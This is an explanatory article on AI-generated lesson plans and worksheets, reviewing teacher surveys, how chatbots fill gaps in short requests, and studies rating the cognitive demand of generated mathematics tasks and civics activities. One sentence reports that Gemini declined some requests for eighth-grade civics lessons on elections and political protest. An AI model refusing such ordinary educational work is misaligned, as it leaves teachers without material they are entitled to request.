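# AI-generated lesson materials: procedural tasks, shallow activities, false content and bias, and how teachers can check and edit them

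## How teachers ask for lessons and how a chatbot answers

AI-generated lesson materials are lesson plans, worksheets, quizzes, readings and similar documents that a teacher gets by typing a request into a chatbot. The chatbot may be general-purpose, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, or an education-specific tool, such as MagicSchool or Khanmigo, which usually runs on a general-purpose model. Each uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The chatbot produces a full plan, with activities, assessment and homework, in seconds.

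Someone then has to decide whether the plan is fit to teach. Researchers report that such materials include mathematics tasks that only rehearse a procedure, activities that ask for little thinking, false content, and a narrow view of history and culture. Teachers faced a similar decision before chatbots existed. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) points out that many already took lessons from online marketplaces, above all Teachers Pay Teachers, and that earlier studies often rated that material low to moderate in quality. For a teacher short of time, the realistic alternative to a chatbot's plan may be a downloaded one.

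### How many teachers use AI, and for which materials

In the 2025–26 school year, 59% of US K–12 educators used AI tools, according to Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Gallup surveyed 1,952 educators between July 28 and August 14, 2026 (Utecht, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*). The share has hardly changed from the year before, when it was six in ten teachers (Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*). Separate research also found that educators' use held steady over the past year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

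Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 US teachers in April and May 2026 and found that 62% had used AI in their work. Of those, 69% had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials (about 43% of all teachers), and 52% to write or plan lessons and units (about 32% of all teachers). Another 40% had used it for learning plans for students at different skill levels, and only 15% for grading or written feedback. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) asked about regular use and found that 37% of teachers used AI at least monthly when preparing to teach, 33% for worksheets and 25% for assessments.

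Occasional use is much more common than daily use. In the Ipsos poll, 44% of teachers did not use AI for planning or other preparation on any day of a typical school week, and 8% used it on all five. The pattern is similar in England. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports surveys of some 8,000 to 10,000 teachers by the polling app Teacher Tapp in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for schoolwork, 54% had used it for lesson planning and 50% for quizzes. But only 14% of teachers had used it to plan their most recent lesson, and 1% had planned that lesson entirely with AI. Most relied on general-purpose chatbots rather than products built for schools.

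Ipsos found that 56% of teachers who use AI thought it had improved their teaching materials a little, 16% a lot, and 28% not at all. These are teachers' own impressions, and a worksheet can look better without being more challenging for students. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that in a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers from February and March 2026, 18% had received formal guidance on using AI, 48% only informal guidance, and 34% none. Training is more common than formal guidance. Education Week (2026) found that by late 2025, half of teachers had attended at least one session on using AI in their work.

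### What a one-sentence request leaves out

For their study of civics lessons, Trust and colleagues typed "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the name of a standard, which is a state's published statement of what students should learn in a given grade. They based this wording on what ten local history teachers said they would write. One request was "Write a lesson plan for The Articles of Confederation and Shays' Rebellion". The Articles were the first US constitution, and the rebellion was an uprising of Massachusetts farmers in 1786–87 that helped to discredit them.

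Those twelve words give only a topic and a type of document. They don't specify what the students already know, such as whether they have met the idea of a federal government. They also leave out the learning goal, which could be to list the weaknesses of the Articles or to argue over whether the farmers had a case. The lesson could last one period or a week, and its sources could be a textbook summary or the farmers' own petitions. The request doesn't specify the kind of thinking wanted either, so a lecture with a quiz would satisfy it as well as a debate would. A colleague would know some of this and ask about the rest, but the chatbots in the civics study generally wrote a full plan without asking.

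People leave things out of requests even when they have the details in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people hired to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window passed on all of it only 34% of the time. Teachers have a harder job because they must first work out the complete instruction. They don't always add the missing details in a follow-up, either. According to Edutopia's *With AI Lessons, Students Sense Your Absence*, teachers in a Turkish trial tended to engage with their AI tool just enough to generate a lesson. Researchers' findings about poor lesson materials mostly concern unguided material, which is produced from a short, general request and not yet revised.

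The civics request is also a zero-shot prompt, meaning it gives the model no examples of the result wanted. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked or labeled examples, as when a teacher pastes in two discussion questions that went well last year and asks for five more like them. A long prompt can still be zero-shot. In *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks*, an experiment on sorting mathematics tasks, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) attached a full page of criteria to every request, but the prompts were zero-shot because they included no sorted tasks.

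### How a model fills the gaps

An LLM handles a request as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For the next position in the text it computes a probability for every token it has available. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. If *r* is the request and *w₁, w₂, …* are the tokens of the plan, the probability of the whole plan is

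P(*w₁* | *r*) × P(*w₂* | *r*, *w₁*) × P(*w₃* | *r*, *w₁*, *w₂*) × …

where the bar means "given". The request appears in every factor. If a teacher adds "the class has already read the Articles", that phrase can shift the odds of every word that follows. If the teacher leaves it out, nothing in *r* favors a plan for students who have read them, and the probabilities depend entirely on what training made likely.

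Developers train a chatbot's language model in two stages. First, they adjust the model until it predicts a huge body of existing text well. If the lesson plans in that text usually open with a warm-up discussion, a warm-up becomes a likely opening. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely, even if they were rare in the original text. The answer to a vague request therefore reflects both what is common in the original text and what the later training rewarded.

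Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining computer code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others, and checked the answers of three models. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as a summary at the beginning, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather where it matters.

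Some requirements of a lesson plan concern format, such as a list of objectives at the top. Others depend on the class, such as an easier version of a source for students who cannot yet read the original. If the pattern seen in travel advice also holds for teaching, a chatbot will meet the format requirements far more reliably than the ones that depend on a particular class, so a plan's finished appearance would be poor evidence that its content suits the students.

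Chatbots also handle unstated requirements inconsistently. When a prompt left a requirement out, results varied more than twice as much from one wording to another as when the prompt stated it. Results also changed between versions of the same model. When the prompt did not ask for an answer that a reader could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce one. A teacher who got a good plan from a vague request in one term may get a different sort of plan from the same words in the next.

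Researchers have measured how models fill gaps with defaults, but they have only inferred why the default lesson looks the way it does. Trust and colleagues noticed that the chatbots used much the same lesson structure for very different standards, and attributed this to the way a chatbot produces words in sequence based on its training data. That is a fair description of how chatbots work, but they did not examine the data. The chatbots in Fox and colleagues' experiment placed too many tasks in the two middle levels of a four-level scale, and the researchers list a surplus of procedural tasks in the training text as one of several possible causes. Yang and colleagues think later training probably taught the models to format lessons well, but they did not test this idea either. Settling the question would require counting the kinds of lessons and tasks in a model's training text, or giving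 one model the same requests before and after its later training.

### Two scales for the thinking a task requires

Of the five omissions, the kind of thinking the teacher wants is the hardest to spot in a finished plan, because a page of activities looks busy whatever thinking it requires. Education researchers call the kind of thinking a task requires of a student its cognitive demand. This is different from how long or hard the calculations are, so twenty long divisions are tedious but may still have very low cognitive demand.

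The usual measure of a mathematics task's demand is the Task Analysis Guide, which Stein and Smith published in 1998. It grew out of a five-year study of mathematics reform in urban middle schools, where researchers found that low-demand tasks almost never led students into complex thinking. The guide has four levels, two of low demand and two of high demand. Fox and colleagues give tasks at all four levels on the same topic (fractions, decimals and percents), so the tasks differ in the thinking they require.

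*Memorization* is the lowest level. The student reproduces a fact, rule or definition learned earlier, for example when a teacher asks for the decimal and percent equivalents of ½ and ¼. For ½, the student recalls 0.5 and 50% without working anything out.

At the second level, *procedures without connections*, the student follows a known method without needing to know why it works. An example is "Convert the fraction 3/8 to a decimal and a percent. Show your work." The student divides 3 by 8 to get 0.375, then moves the decimal point to get 37.5%. Asking students to show their work does not raise the level, because they can do it by writing down the steps.

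*Procedures with connections* is the first of the high levels. Here the student still follows a broad method, but one that exposes the idea underneath. Fox and colleagues' example is to find the decimal and percent equivalents of 3/5 on a grid of ten squares by ten. Three fifths of the grid is 60 squares out of 100, and the student can see that 0.60 and 60% are two names for the same area. (Their article also prints the task with 3/8, which is harder, since the student must then deal with half a square.)

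The top level, *doing mathematics*, gives the student no rehearsed method, so the student has to find one and justify it. The student shades six small squares in a rectangle and uses the diagram to explain how to find the shaded area as a percent, a decimal and a fraction. If the rectangle has four rows and ten columns, one student may reason that a column is a tenth of the area, so six squares make a column and a half, or 15%. Another may start from 6/40.

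A task's level depends partly on what the class has already learned. Students can answer from memory only if they have learned the facts, and whether a procedure counts as known depends on earlier teaching. A student who has never seen the decimal for ¼, for example, needs a calculation or a diagram to find it. If a request doesn't say what the students know, the level of the tasks can't be fully determined, however carefully the chatbot words them.

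For other subjects, researchers often use Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale published in 1956 and revised to its present form in 2001. Its lower-order levels are remember, understand and apply, and its higher-order levels are analyze, evaluate and create. Trust and colleagues sorted civics activities by this scale, and all the examples below come from plans that chatbots wrote for the researchers.

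| Level | What the student does | A civics activity |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls facts and basic concepts | Says what he or she knows about US elections in a quick opening discussion |
| Understand | Explains ideas or concepts | Writes a short reflection on what the lesson taught about checks and balances |
| Apply | Uses information in a new situation | Plays a role that the teacher has assigned in a mock protest |
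| Analyze | Draws connections among ideas | Examines how political cartoons portray civic, political and private life |
| Evaluate | Justifies a stand or decision | Judges from primary sources how far Native Americans influenced the creation of the US government |
| Create | Produces new or original work | Invents a case in which federal and state constitutional protections conflict |

The mock protest is the entry a busy reader is most likely to misjudge. It gets students out of their seats, but Trust and colleagues count it as lower order because students mainly use materials and directions the teacher supplies. The activity would rank higher on the scale if students had to decide what to protest about and defend their choice.

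### Older models and newer ones

Most of the research on AI-generated lessons tested models from 2023 to 2025. Trust and colleagues collected their lesson plans in August 2024 from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Copilot. Fox and colleagues used newer tools in their experiment, including the free versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5 and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, but later models have replaced those too, and they present their results as a snapshot. Models have since become much better at mathematics and factual work, so error rates from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to how often a current model will get a date or a sum wrong.

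Findings about the choice of tasks may stay accurate for longer. A model that converts 3/8 without fail can still produce thirty conversions when asked for a fractions worksheet, because solving a problem and choosing one worth setting are different abilities. Developers can automatically check the answer to a sum and train on the result. Whether a task is good depends on the goal and the students, which the short request leaves out and which skill in arithmetic can't supply. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, though they come from older models and other jobs. In their experiment, o3-mini, a model built to reason before it answers, met 44.7% of the unstated requirements, only a little above the average of 41.1%. Most updates left behavior stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases the newer version did worse. How much the models of 2026 have improved at choosing tasks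 is an open question, and the older percentages are a better guide to which faults to look for than to how often a teacher will find them.

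## Checking whether mathematics tasks ask for more than a procedure

A teacher can place a generated mathematics task on the Task Analysis Guide by solving it as a student in the class would and noting where each step comes from. At the lowest level, the student recalls the steps from memory. At the second, the steps come from a method that the wording or a recent lesson supplies, and at the third, they come from the idea behind the method. At the highest level, the student has to work out the steps. Asking students to show their work or explain it doesn't raise the level by itself. In the version of the guide printed by Fox and colleagues, a task stays at the second level, "procedures without connections", if the explanation only has to describe the steps.

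Requests for explanations and drawings can make a task look more demanding than it is on a quick read. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Tools Transform Low-Demand Math Tasks?*, gave MagicSchool the recall question about the decimal and percent equivalents of ½ and ¼ and asked for a version at the level of procedures with connections. In the new version, which used 3/4 and 2/5, students had to convert each fraction to a decimal by long division and explain how the division relates to the fraction's meaning. They then had to turn the decimals into percents, draw each fraction, for example as a pie chart, and explain how the drawing supports the conversion. The expert raters called the additions "window dressing" and placed the new version at the level of procedures without connections.

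A student can divide 3 by 4 to get 0.75, write 75%, and only then draw three quarters of a pie, so the drawing doesn't help them find the answer. With a ten-by-ten grid, the student would read the decimal off the picture. The rating is somewhat debatable, because the question about division and the meaning of the fraction is a good one, since 3 ÷ 4 is what each person gets when four people share three pizzas. But a student can still answer "I divided the top by the bottom", and it's safer to judge a task by the weakest answer it accepts. A quick check is to cross out the story and the drawing. If the same calculation still gives the full answer, they didn't make the task more demanding.

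### Ten requests for a more demanding task

*Assessing Concepts, Procedures, and Cognitive Demand of ChatGPT-generated Mathematical Tasks* (Sapkota and Bondurant, 2024) gives early evidence of procedural bias, a tendency to produce tasks that students solve by carrying out a known method. Sapkota and Bondurant, who train mathematics teachers in the United States, asked ChatGPT in 2023 for tasks on multiplying fractions with an area model, in which a rectangle stands for one whole. The student cuts the rectangle in one direction and shades the first fraction, then cuts it in the other direction and shades the second. The region where the shaded parts overlap is the product.

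Sapkota and Bondurant began with a plain request, then tried the adjectives that mathematics educators use for demanding tasks. When those failed, they added a definition of cognitive demand and finally described the rectangle they wanted. They generated around 50 tasks and published ten, one for each wording of the request. They rated the tasks separately, then resolved their disagreements.

| | What the request specified | What ChatGPT's task involved | Authors' rating |
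|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An instructional task | The area of a kitchen floor, then of two such floors | Procedures without connections |
| 2 | A problem-solving task | Bags of soil for a garden, then for one twice as long and twice as wide | Procedures with connections |
| 3 | A rigorous task | The total area of three sections of a park | Procedures without connections |
| 4 | A cognitively demanding question | Glass for three sections of a greenhouse | Procedures without connections |
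| 5 | A high-level cognitively demanding task | A rectangular design in a triangular church window | Procedures without connections |
| 6 | A rich task | The total amount of pizza in two rectangular pizzas | None (faulty) |
| 7 | A demanding task, defined as one that needs complex, non-algorithmic thinking | A drawing of 5/6 × 7/8 | Procedures without connections |
| 8 | The same, plus exploring mathematical concepts and relationships | Fabric for three patches of a quilt, with an explanation | Procedures with connections |
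| 9 | A demanding task that requires partitioning a rectangle | A square inside a divided rectangle | None (faulty) |
| 10 | The same, with the rectangle as one unit | The space that two small rectangles leave uncovered in a large one | Procedures with connections |

The authors rated five tasks as "procedures without connections" and three as "procedures with connections". They rated none as "doing mathematics", the level they most wanted. They left Tasks 6 and 9 unrated because the mathematics was wrong or too vague to follow. Task 5 has a fault they don't mention. Its rectangle is supposed to take up two thirds of the triangular window, but a rectangle inside a triangle can cover at most half of it. A teacher therefore has to check separately whether a task works and what level it is.

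Sapkota and Bondurant suspect that words such as "rigorous" made so little difference because ChatGPT interpreted "cognitively demanding" as "involving more steps". Several of the tasks fit this explanation. The plain request produced one multiplication and a doubling, while "rigorous" and "cognitively demanding" each produced three multiplications followed by an addition. ChatGPT also made the descriptions sound harder, giving the park a "complex layout" and the greenhouse "intricate sections". After the researchers defined demanding tasks by their "complex non algorithmic thinking", ChatGPT wrote a task that called for a "complex area model" of a single product. That task has only one multiplication, so extra steps can't be the whole explanation. The researchers call for further study, and one simple test would be to ask for demanding tasks while allowing the student only one calculation.

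The counts cover ten selected tasks on one topic, so they don't give a rate even for ChatGPT in 2023. The results may also not be independent. The seventh task mentions an area model although its request didn't, which suggests that the chat still contained earlier requests.

Some of the ratings are debatable too, and Sapkota and Bondurant warn that educators can rate the same task differently. Task 8 is almost the same as Task 3, with three rectangles to multiply out and add up. They rated it higher because they judged that it used multiple representations and required reasoning. But students have to explain how they arrived at their solution, and a list of steps would be enough for that. A stricter rater could move Task 8 down, which would leave only two of the eight rated tasks at a high level.

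### Laborious arithmetic in a very small park

Task 3 shows why a page full of hard fractions may still require little thought. Students are planning a city park with three sections. One is 3/8 of a meter long and 5/6 of a meter wide, another is 4/7 by 2/3, and the last is 1/5 by 3/4. The task tells students to use an area model to find the area of each section and then to find the combined area. A student who knows that area is length times width can work like this:

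- 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48 = 5/16
- 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21
- 1/5 × 3/4 = 3/20

To add the results, the student needs a common denominator for 16, 21 and 20. The smallest is 1,680, so the sum is 525/1680 + 640/1680 + 252/1680 = 1417/1680 of a square meter, or about 0.84.

Most of the work is in the last line, where students add fractions. A student who gets the wrong total may understand multiplication but have made a mistake converting 8/21 to 640/1680, so the teacher learns little about the topic of the lesson. The multiplication is one rule applied three times, and students make no decisions because the task gives them every length and width in the order they need them. They can skip the area model, or just sketch three rectangles and label the sides.

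The whole park would fit under a small table, and its narrowest section is 20 centimeters by 75. A student who pictured the park would notice at once that it is too small, but the calculation doesn't require picturing it. Changing meters to kilometers would make the size believable without changing the numbers, but the task would be no more demanding.

Sapkota and Bondurant give an example of the kind of task they had hoped to get. Harry eats 1/3 of a cake and puts the leftovers in the fridge. His brother James eats 2/5 of the leftovers. Students have to find how much of the cake James ate, show their process in a mathematical representation, and explain how the two connect.

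To draw it, the student starts with a rectangle for the whole cake and cuts it into three equal columns. Harry's third is one column, so two columns remain. James eats two fifths of those, so the student cuts the whole cake into five equal rows, which makes 15 equal pieces. James's share is the four pieces where two of the rows cross the two remaining columns, so he eats 4/15 of the cake.

The drawing also explains the rule for multiplying fractions:

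2/5 × 2/3 = (2 × 2)/(5 × 3) = 4/15

The denominators multiply because cutting three columns into five rows makes 15 pieces. The numerators multiply because James's share is two rows deep and two columns wide. The student also has to keep track of the whole that each fraction refers to. The 2/5 refers to the leftovers, the answer refers to the whole cake, and the 2/3 that links them doesn't appear in the problem. A student who takes 2/5 of the whole cake shades six pieces and gets 6/15. One who forgets Harry's column at the end counts four pieces out of ten. The teacher can tell from either answer what the student has misunderstood, whereas a wrong total for the park could have almost any cause.

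The choice of numbers also matters. Sapkota and Bondurant distinguish products where students must cut the pieces again from products where they don't. Half of 2/5 is easy to see because there are two fifths and the student takes one of them. Half of 1/4 is harder because the student has to split the quarter. The cake problem is the harder kind, and a teacher can tell which kind a generated problem is by trying to draw it.

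Sapkota and Bondurant rate the cake task as high demand for fourth or fifth graders because it doesn't indicate a procedure and asks students to justify their reasoning. The task would be routine for a class that has just done six problems about leftover cake. In *The Professional Knowledge Required for High-quality AI-generated Mathematics Lesson Planning*, Nucci, Liu and colleagues give students' prior knowledge as one reason it isn't enough to ask ChatGPT for "a rich task about proportionality for 7th graders".

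### Missing ideas behind the method

A task or plan has a conceptual gap when it covers a method but leaves out something a student would need to understand the method. The gap is easy to miss because everything on the page may be correct.

Some tasks name a representation but never use it. The phrase "area model" appears in most of Sapkota and Bondurant's ten tasks, but none of them requires students to explain why they cut the length into as many parts as the denominator, shade as many as the numerator, and read the product from the overlap. Sapkota and Bondurant asked ChatGPT specifically for partitioning in their last two requests and still got tasks about multiplying length by width. When they then asked what partitioning means for fractions, ChatGPT defined it correctly. A chatbot's ability to define a concept is therefore weak evidence that its tasks will make students use it. In Task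 3, a single section of the park would have been enough if students had to draw it inside a square meter and show where the 15 and the 48 come from.

A worksheet may also teach a rule without explaining why it works. This is likely with division of fractions, since many students learn to turn the second fraction upside down and multiply without learning why. For 3/4 ÷ 1/8, the rule gives 3/4 × 8 = 6. The rule works because the answer is the number of eighths that fit into three quarters. Eight eighths fit into one whole, so three quarters of eight, or six, fit into three quarters. A worksheet can contain thirty such divisions without a single question about how many of one fraction fit into the other.

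In *What Kind of Mathematics Teacher is ChatGPT?*, Cameron and Mesiti (2024) used a carefully worded prompt, informed by research, to generate four lesson plans for teaching division of fractions in Years 7 or 8, when students are about 12 to 14. The plans seemed suitable for identifying what to teach, but they lacked detail on the practices that help teachers teach it meaningfully. Rubel and Goidel (2026), in *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, summarize the standard structure that Cameron and Mesiti found, in which the plan introduces the key procedures or concepts, demonstrates the skills with examples, and then gives students more problems to practice. This structure offers limited support for reasoning, argument or justification. Four plans are a small sample, but because the prompt was written with care, the gap can't be explained simply by poor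 prompting.

A task may also lack any step that would expose a misconception. Many students believe that multiplying always makes a number bigger. In Task 3 the first product, 5/16, is smaller than both 3/8 and 5/6, but students can write it down without comparing them. Task 2, the garden, comes closer to exposing a misconception. The garden measures 2/3 of a meter by 3/4 of a meter, so its area is 1/2 square meter, and at two bags of soil per square meter it needs one bag. The task then doubles both the length and the width. A student might expect to need two bags, but the new area is 4/3 × 3/2 = 2 square meters, which takes four. Students would easily notice the difference if they had to predict the number of bags before calculating. ChatGPT's version doesn't ask for a prediction, so a student can multiply correctly without noticing it.

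AI tools can write such steps. Fox and colleagues gave Coteach, a tool for mathematics teachers, a true-or-false question about whether 4/100 is less than 4/96. Coteach turned it into a story about two classes that had finished 4 of 100 and 4 of 96 planned garden squares, in which students had to predict, without working out decimals, which class had completed the greater fraction. A student who thinks a bigger denominator means a bigger fraction will choose the wrong class and have to defend that choice. The tool then added six more parts, and the raters judged the result too demanding for the level they had requested.

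Real-world settings can hide a gap in a task by making it look relevant. *The Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Mathematics Education* (Walkington, 2024) describes a teacher who asked MagicSchool for a lesson based on students' interest in the rapper That Mexican OT. The tool suggested making a playlist, representing each song as a cylinder, and calculating the cylinders' volume and surface area. A song has no volume, so the music adds nothing to the mathematics. In another of Walkington's examples, one of the last humans alive defeats a robot army by factoring 2*x*² + 5*x* − 3. Teachers can ask whether anyone in the story would want to know the answer. James might well wonder how much of the cake he ate, but someone making a playlist has no reason to calculate a song's surface area.

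### Results that point the other way, and newer models

Not every early study found mainly low-level tasks. Koçyiğit Gürbüz, Alan and Yıldız (2024), in *Examination of Grade 7 Ratio Concept Tasks Designed by ChatGPT*, used the same guide to rate tasks from ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4. Their requests asked for tasks that would introduce, deepen or assess a stated learning objective, without mentioning cognitive demand. In response to the first request, each version produced an introductory task and a recall task. The researchers rated three of these four tasks as procedures with connections and one, by ChatGPT 3.5, as memorization.

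Their ratings look generous, however. In one of ChatGPT 4's tasks, students learn that each slice of pizza sells for 2 dollars and must then find the cost of one slice, so the question contains its own answer, at least in the English version of the article. The researchers gave the task a high rating partly because students enter their results in a table, which the researchers counted as using multiple representations. Fox and colleagues' raters, who dismissed a pie chart as decoration, might well have disagreed. The study is better evidence of differences in how raters apply the guide than of ChatGPT having overcome the problem.

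Newer models rarely produce unsolvable problems. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that 99.9% of the mathematics items generated by GPT-5.2 and 100% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash (rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent) were solvable, compared with 98.3% of items written by people. It also reports that 99.9% of the models' items related to the unit, compared with 85.4% of the human ones. Faults like those in Tasks 6 and 9 are therefore much less likely now. But Task 3 would pass on all of these measures, because it is understandable, solvable and related to a unit on multiplying fractions.

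The most encouraging recent result comes from *Mathematics Learning Task Quality in Teacher-GenAI Collaboration*, a study of 28 teachers presented in April 2026. The tasks they designed with AI for instruction were typically high in cognitive demand and in requests for explanation, but weaker in connecting different areas of mathematics and in adapting to different students. This is good evidence that material made with AI can be demanding, but it doesn't show what to expect from unguided material, because the teachers helped design these tasks.

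Other recent results are less encouraging. In Fox and colleagues' experiment, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tools raised a low-demand task to the requested level 64% of the time, even with the guide attached. Rubel and Goidel also cite two 2025 articles, one by Gurl and colleagues and one by Walkington, as evidence that AI-generated mathematics lessons tend to center on the teacher. Walkington's article may not report a separate test, because it has the same title as her 2024 paper, which reviews other research.

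None of these studies repeats Sapkota and Bondurant's ten requests with a model from 2026. Doing so would take little effort and would show directly whether asking for "cognitively demanding" tasks still produces longer sums.

### When a procedural task is the right choice

Some teachers and researchers would object that a sheet of procedures is not a fault. Students need practice, and many good lessons begin with a teacher demonstrating a method. In direct instruction, the teacher explains and models the mathematics, and students then practice, first with feedback and later alone. The usual alternative is dialogic instruction, in which students work together on unfamiliar problems, compare their methods and justify their reasoning. Rubel and Goidel had ChatGPT-4 write 45 eighth-grade lesson plans on probability in December 2024. The plans favored direct instruction under all three versions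 of the prompt, judging by their instructions for the teacher.

Rubel and Goidel cite a 2018 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, in which Stockard and colleagues covered half a century of research on direct instruction curricula. Supporters emphasize that direct instruction is effective for students who are having difficulties. Critics worry that it can be reduced to rote work and obedience in schools that serve poor communities, which Haberman called a "pedagogy of poverty". On this view, the least advantaged students learn to follow rules while wealthier students learn to reason and argue.

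Dialogic instruction has its own problems with fairness. Confident, high-status students can dominate a discussion. Lubienski found in 2000 that problems set in real-world contexts could put working-class students at a disadvantage, because the contexts involved unfamiliar references and expectations. Teachers also use dialogic instruction less often, so researchers know less about what it can achieve. Rubel and Goidel object that ChatGPT's plans commit a teacher to one side of a contested question without any sign that there was a choice to make. This is a narrower complaint than saying that direct instruction is bad.

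Much of this dispute is about how to teach, which is separate from the level of a task. Rubel and Goidel note that both approaches aim for conceptual as well as procedural understanding, and that both value practice and rigorous tasks. A teacher can draw the 15 pieces of cake on the board, explain why the denominators multiply, and then set a similar problem about a garden. This is direct instruction, but it still shows students the idea behind the rule. A group may discuss Task 3 for half an hour without ever reaching that idea. A teacher-led format is therefore a poor reason to reject a generated plan. Evidence for direct instruction also doesn't justify tasks that leave out the underlying idea.

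Procedural practice can build fluency and prepare students for tests. Walkington criticizes AI products built around simple, repetitive tasks, but she grants that help with skill practice is valuable because schools hold students accountable for those skills. A first-year teacher in one of her studies had wanted students to think critically but, under pressure over test scores, was building a curriculum that was "just test questions". A more experienced algebra teacher told Walkington that the main problem was gaps in what students already knew, and compared the usual remedies to a city patching potholes. For a class with such gaps, well-chosen exercises may do more good than an open problem the students can't start.

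Whether a procedural task is a fault depends on its purpose. If students already understand why the rule for multiplying fractions works and now need speed and accuracy, a sheet of plain multiplication problems is a sensible choice. It would also be better practice than Task 3, which has only three multiplications and a long addition. If the goal is for students to see why the rule works, neither the sheet nor Task 3 is suitable.

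A task can be reasonable on its own and still add to an excess of similar tasks. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many published curricula already contain too many low-demand tasks, and a generated worksheet may add more. Making every task as open as possible isn't practical, because tasks at the level of "doing mathematics" take time and are hard to run well. Fox and colleagues chose "procedures with connections" as their target because teachers are more likely to be able to fit such tasks in. A teacher can check the balance of a unit by writing the level beside each task and looking at the whole list. Ten exercises are reasonable practice after a lesson built on the cake problem, but if two weeks of fractions contain nothing but exercises, students may learn to multiply fractions without finding out why the method works.

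## Checking how much thinking the activities require and how often they repeat

In history or civics, a unit that requires little thinking is harder to spot than two weeks of fraction exercises, because discussions, posters and role plays look more varied than rows of sums. Trust and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy to classify the 2,230 activities in 310 civics plans written by chatbots, and found that only about 10% required students to analyze, evaluate or create. A teacher can use the same method on a single plan, though some of the researchers' rules substantially affect the percentages.

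### Ten teachers, two requests and three chatbots

The researchers asked ten local history teachers how they would word a request for an AI-generated lesson. Most wrote broad requests, such as asking for a one-day lesson on a topic for a ninth-grade class. Three were somewhat more specific and asked, for example, for a lesson based on primary sources (documents from the period). Only two would have sent a follow-up message to improve the first answer, so the researchers analyzed only first answers.

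The researchers named only the standard in their request, while all three teacher requests they quote as typical include a grade level, and one mentions a 43-minute class period. The plans might have been a little better with those details.

A second version of the request was for a "highly interactive" lesson. In August 2024 the researchers gave both versions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. That should have produced 318 plans, but Gemini declined some requests, including ones about elections and political protest, leaving 310. A later conference abstract on the same research, *Hype, Help, or Harm?*, reports 311 plans but the same number of activities.

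The four researchers worked through the first 12 plans together to agree on how to use the scale. Two of them then coded all the plans, the other two checked the codes, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. When a section of a plan offered several activities to choose from, they counted the options as one activity and coded it at the level of the most demanding option. They rated multicultural content separately.

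### What students would mostly be doing

| Level | In class | Extension or homework | Share of all activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,002 | 8 | 45% |
| Understand | 378 | 84 | 21% |
| Apply | 412 | 133 | 24% |
| Analyze | 72 | 13 | 4% |
| Evaluate | 30 | 1 | 1% |
| Create | 38 | 60 | 4% |

The "Remember" level includes a lot of listening. ChatGPT's plan on US elections opened with a quick discussion, followed by a slide presentation. The researchers put both at this level because students only had to recall facts and then hear more of them.

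The 310 plans contained 140 in-class activities at the three higher levels, fewer than one for every two lessons. Higher-level activities were more common in extensions and homework, where they made up about 25% of activities, compared with 7% in class. Most of that difference comes from Gemini, whose plans reached the higher levels in 55 of 65 extension sections (85%) but in 58 of 615 in-class activities (9%). For Copilot, the figures were 15% in extensions and 5% in class. ChatGPT's extensions and homework mostly had students apply what they had just learned.

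Gemini's 85% overstates how demanding its extension sections were, because they were often lists of options and the researchers coded each list by its hardest item. One list, on British influences on American government, ranged from researching a British institution to writing a persuasive essay. A student who chose the research could finish the homework by summarizing an encyclopedia entry. Still, the lists contained some of the best ideas in the plans, and because they came at the end, a class that runs out of time may not reach them. A teacher who finds a plan dull should read its extension section before discarding it.

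Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference to how much thinking the activities required. In Gemini's plans, the share of "remember" activities fell from 61% to 43%, but "understand" and "apply" activities replaced them, and "create" activities fell from 9% to 8%. Copilot's results hardly changed. Across the three chatbots, higher-order activities stayed below 10% under both requests. Similarly, asking for "rigorous" fraction tasks produced longer sums. Students in an "interactive" lesson can talk and move about a lot while repeating what the teacher has just told them.

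### Judging the activity by what students do

Many activities in the study told students to "analyze" something when they would be explaining it or applying what they knew. In these cases, Trust and colleagues ignored the chatbot's verb and chose the level that fit the work, which is the study's most useful rule for anyone checking a plan. In one ChatGPT plan on checks and balances, an activity called "Group Activity and Analysis" had students review a primary source, answer questions and join a class discussion. The researchers coded it as "understand" because students only had to show that they had followed material the teacher had already presented.

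Here is how the rule works on an activity constructed for this purpose. A plan has the heading "Analyze the causes of Shays' Rebellion". Groups read a one-page handout and answer three questions:

- What taxes did the farmers have to pay?
- Why couldn't many of them pay their debts?
- Why was the national government too weak to put down the rebellion?

The teacher covers the heading, writes the shortest full-mark answer to each question, and checks where each answer comes from. If the handout states all three answers, students can copy a phrase for the first question and rephrase a sentence for each of the other two. The questions are then at the "understand" level, so the heading should say "explain".

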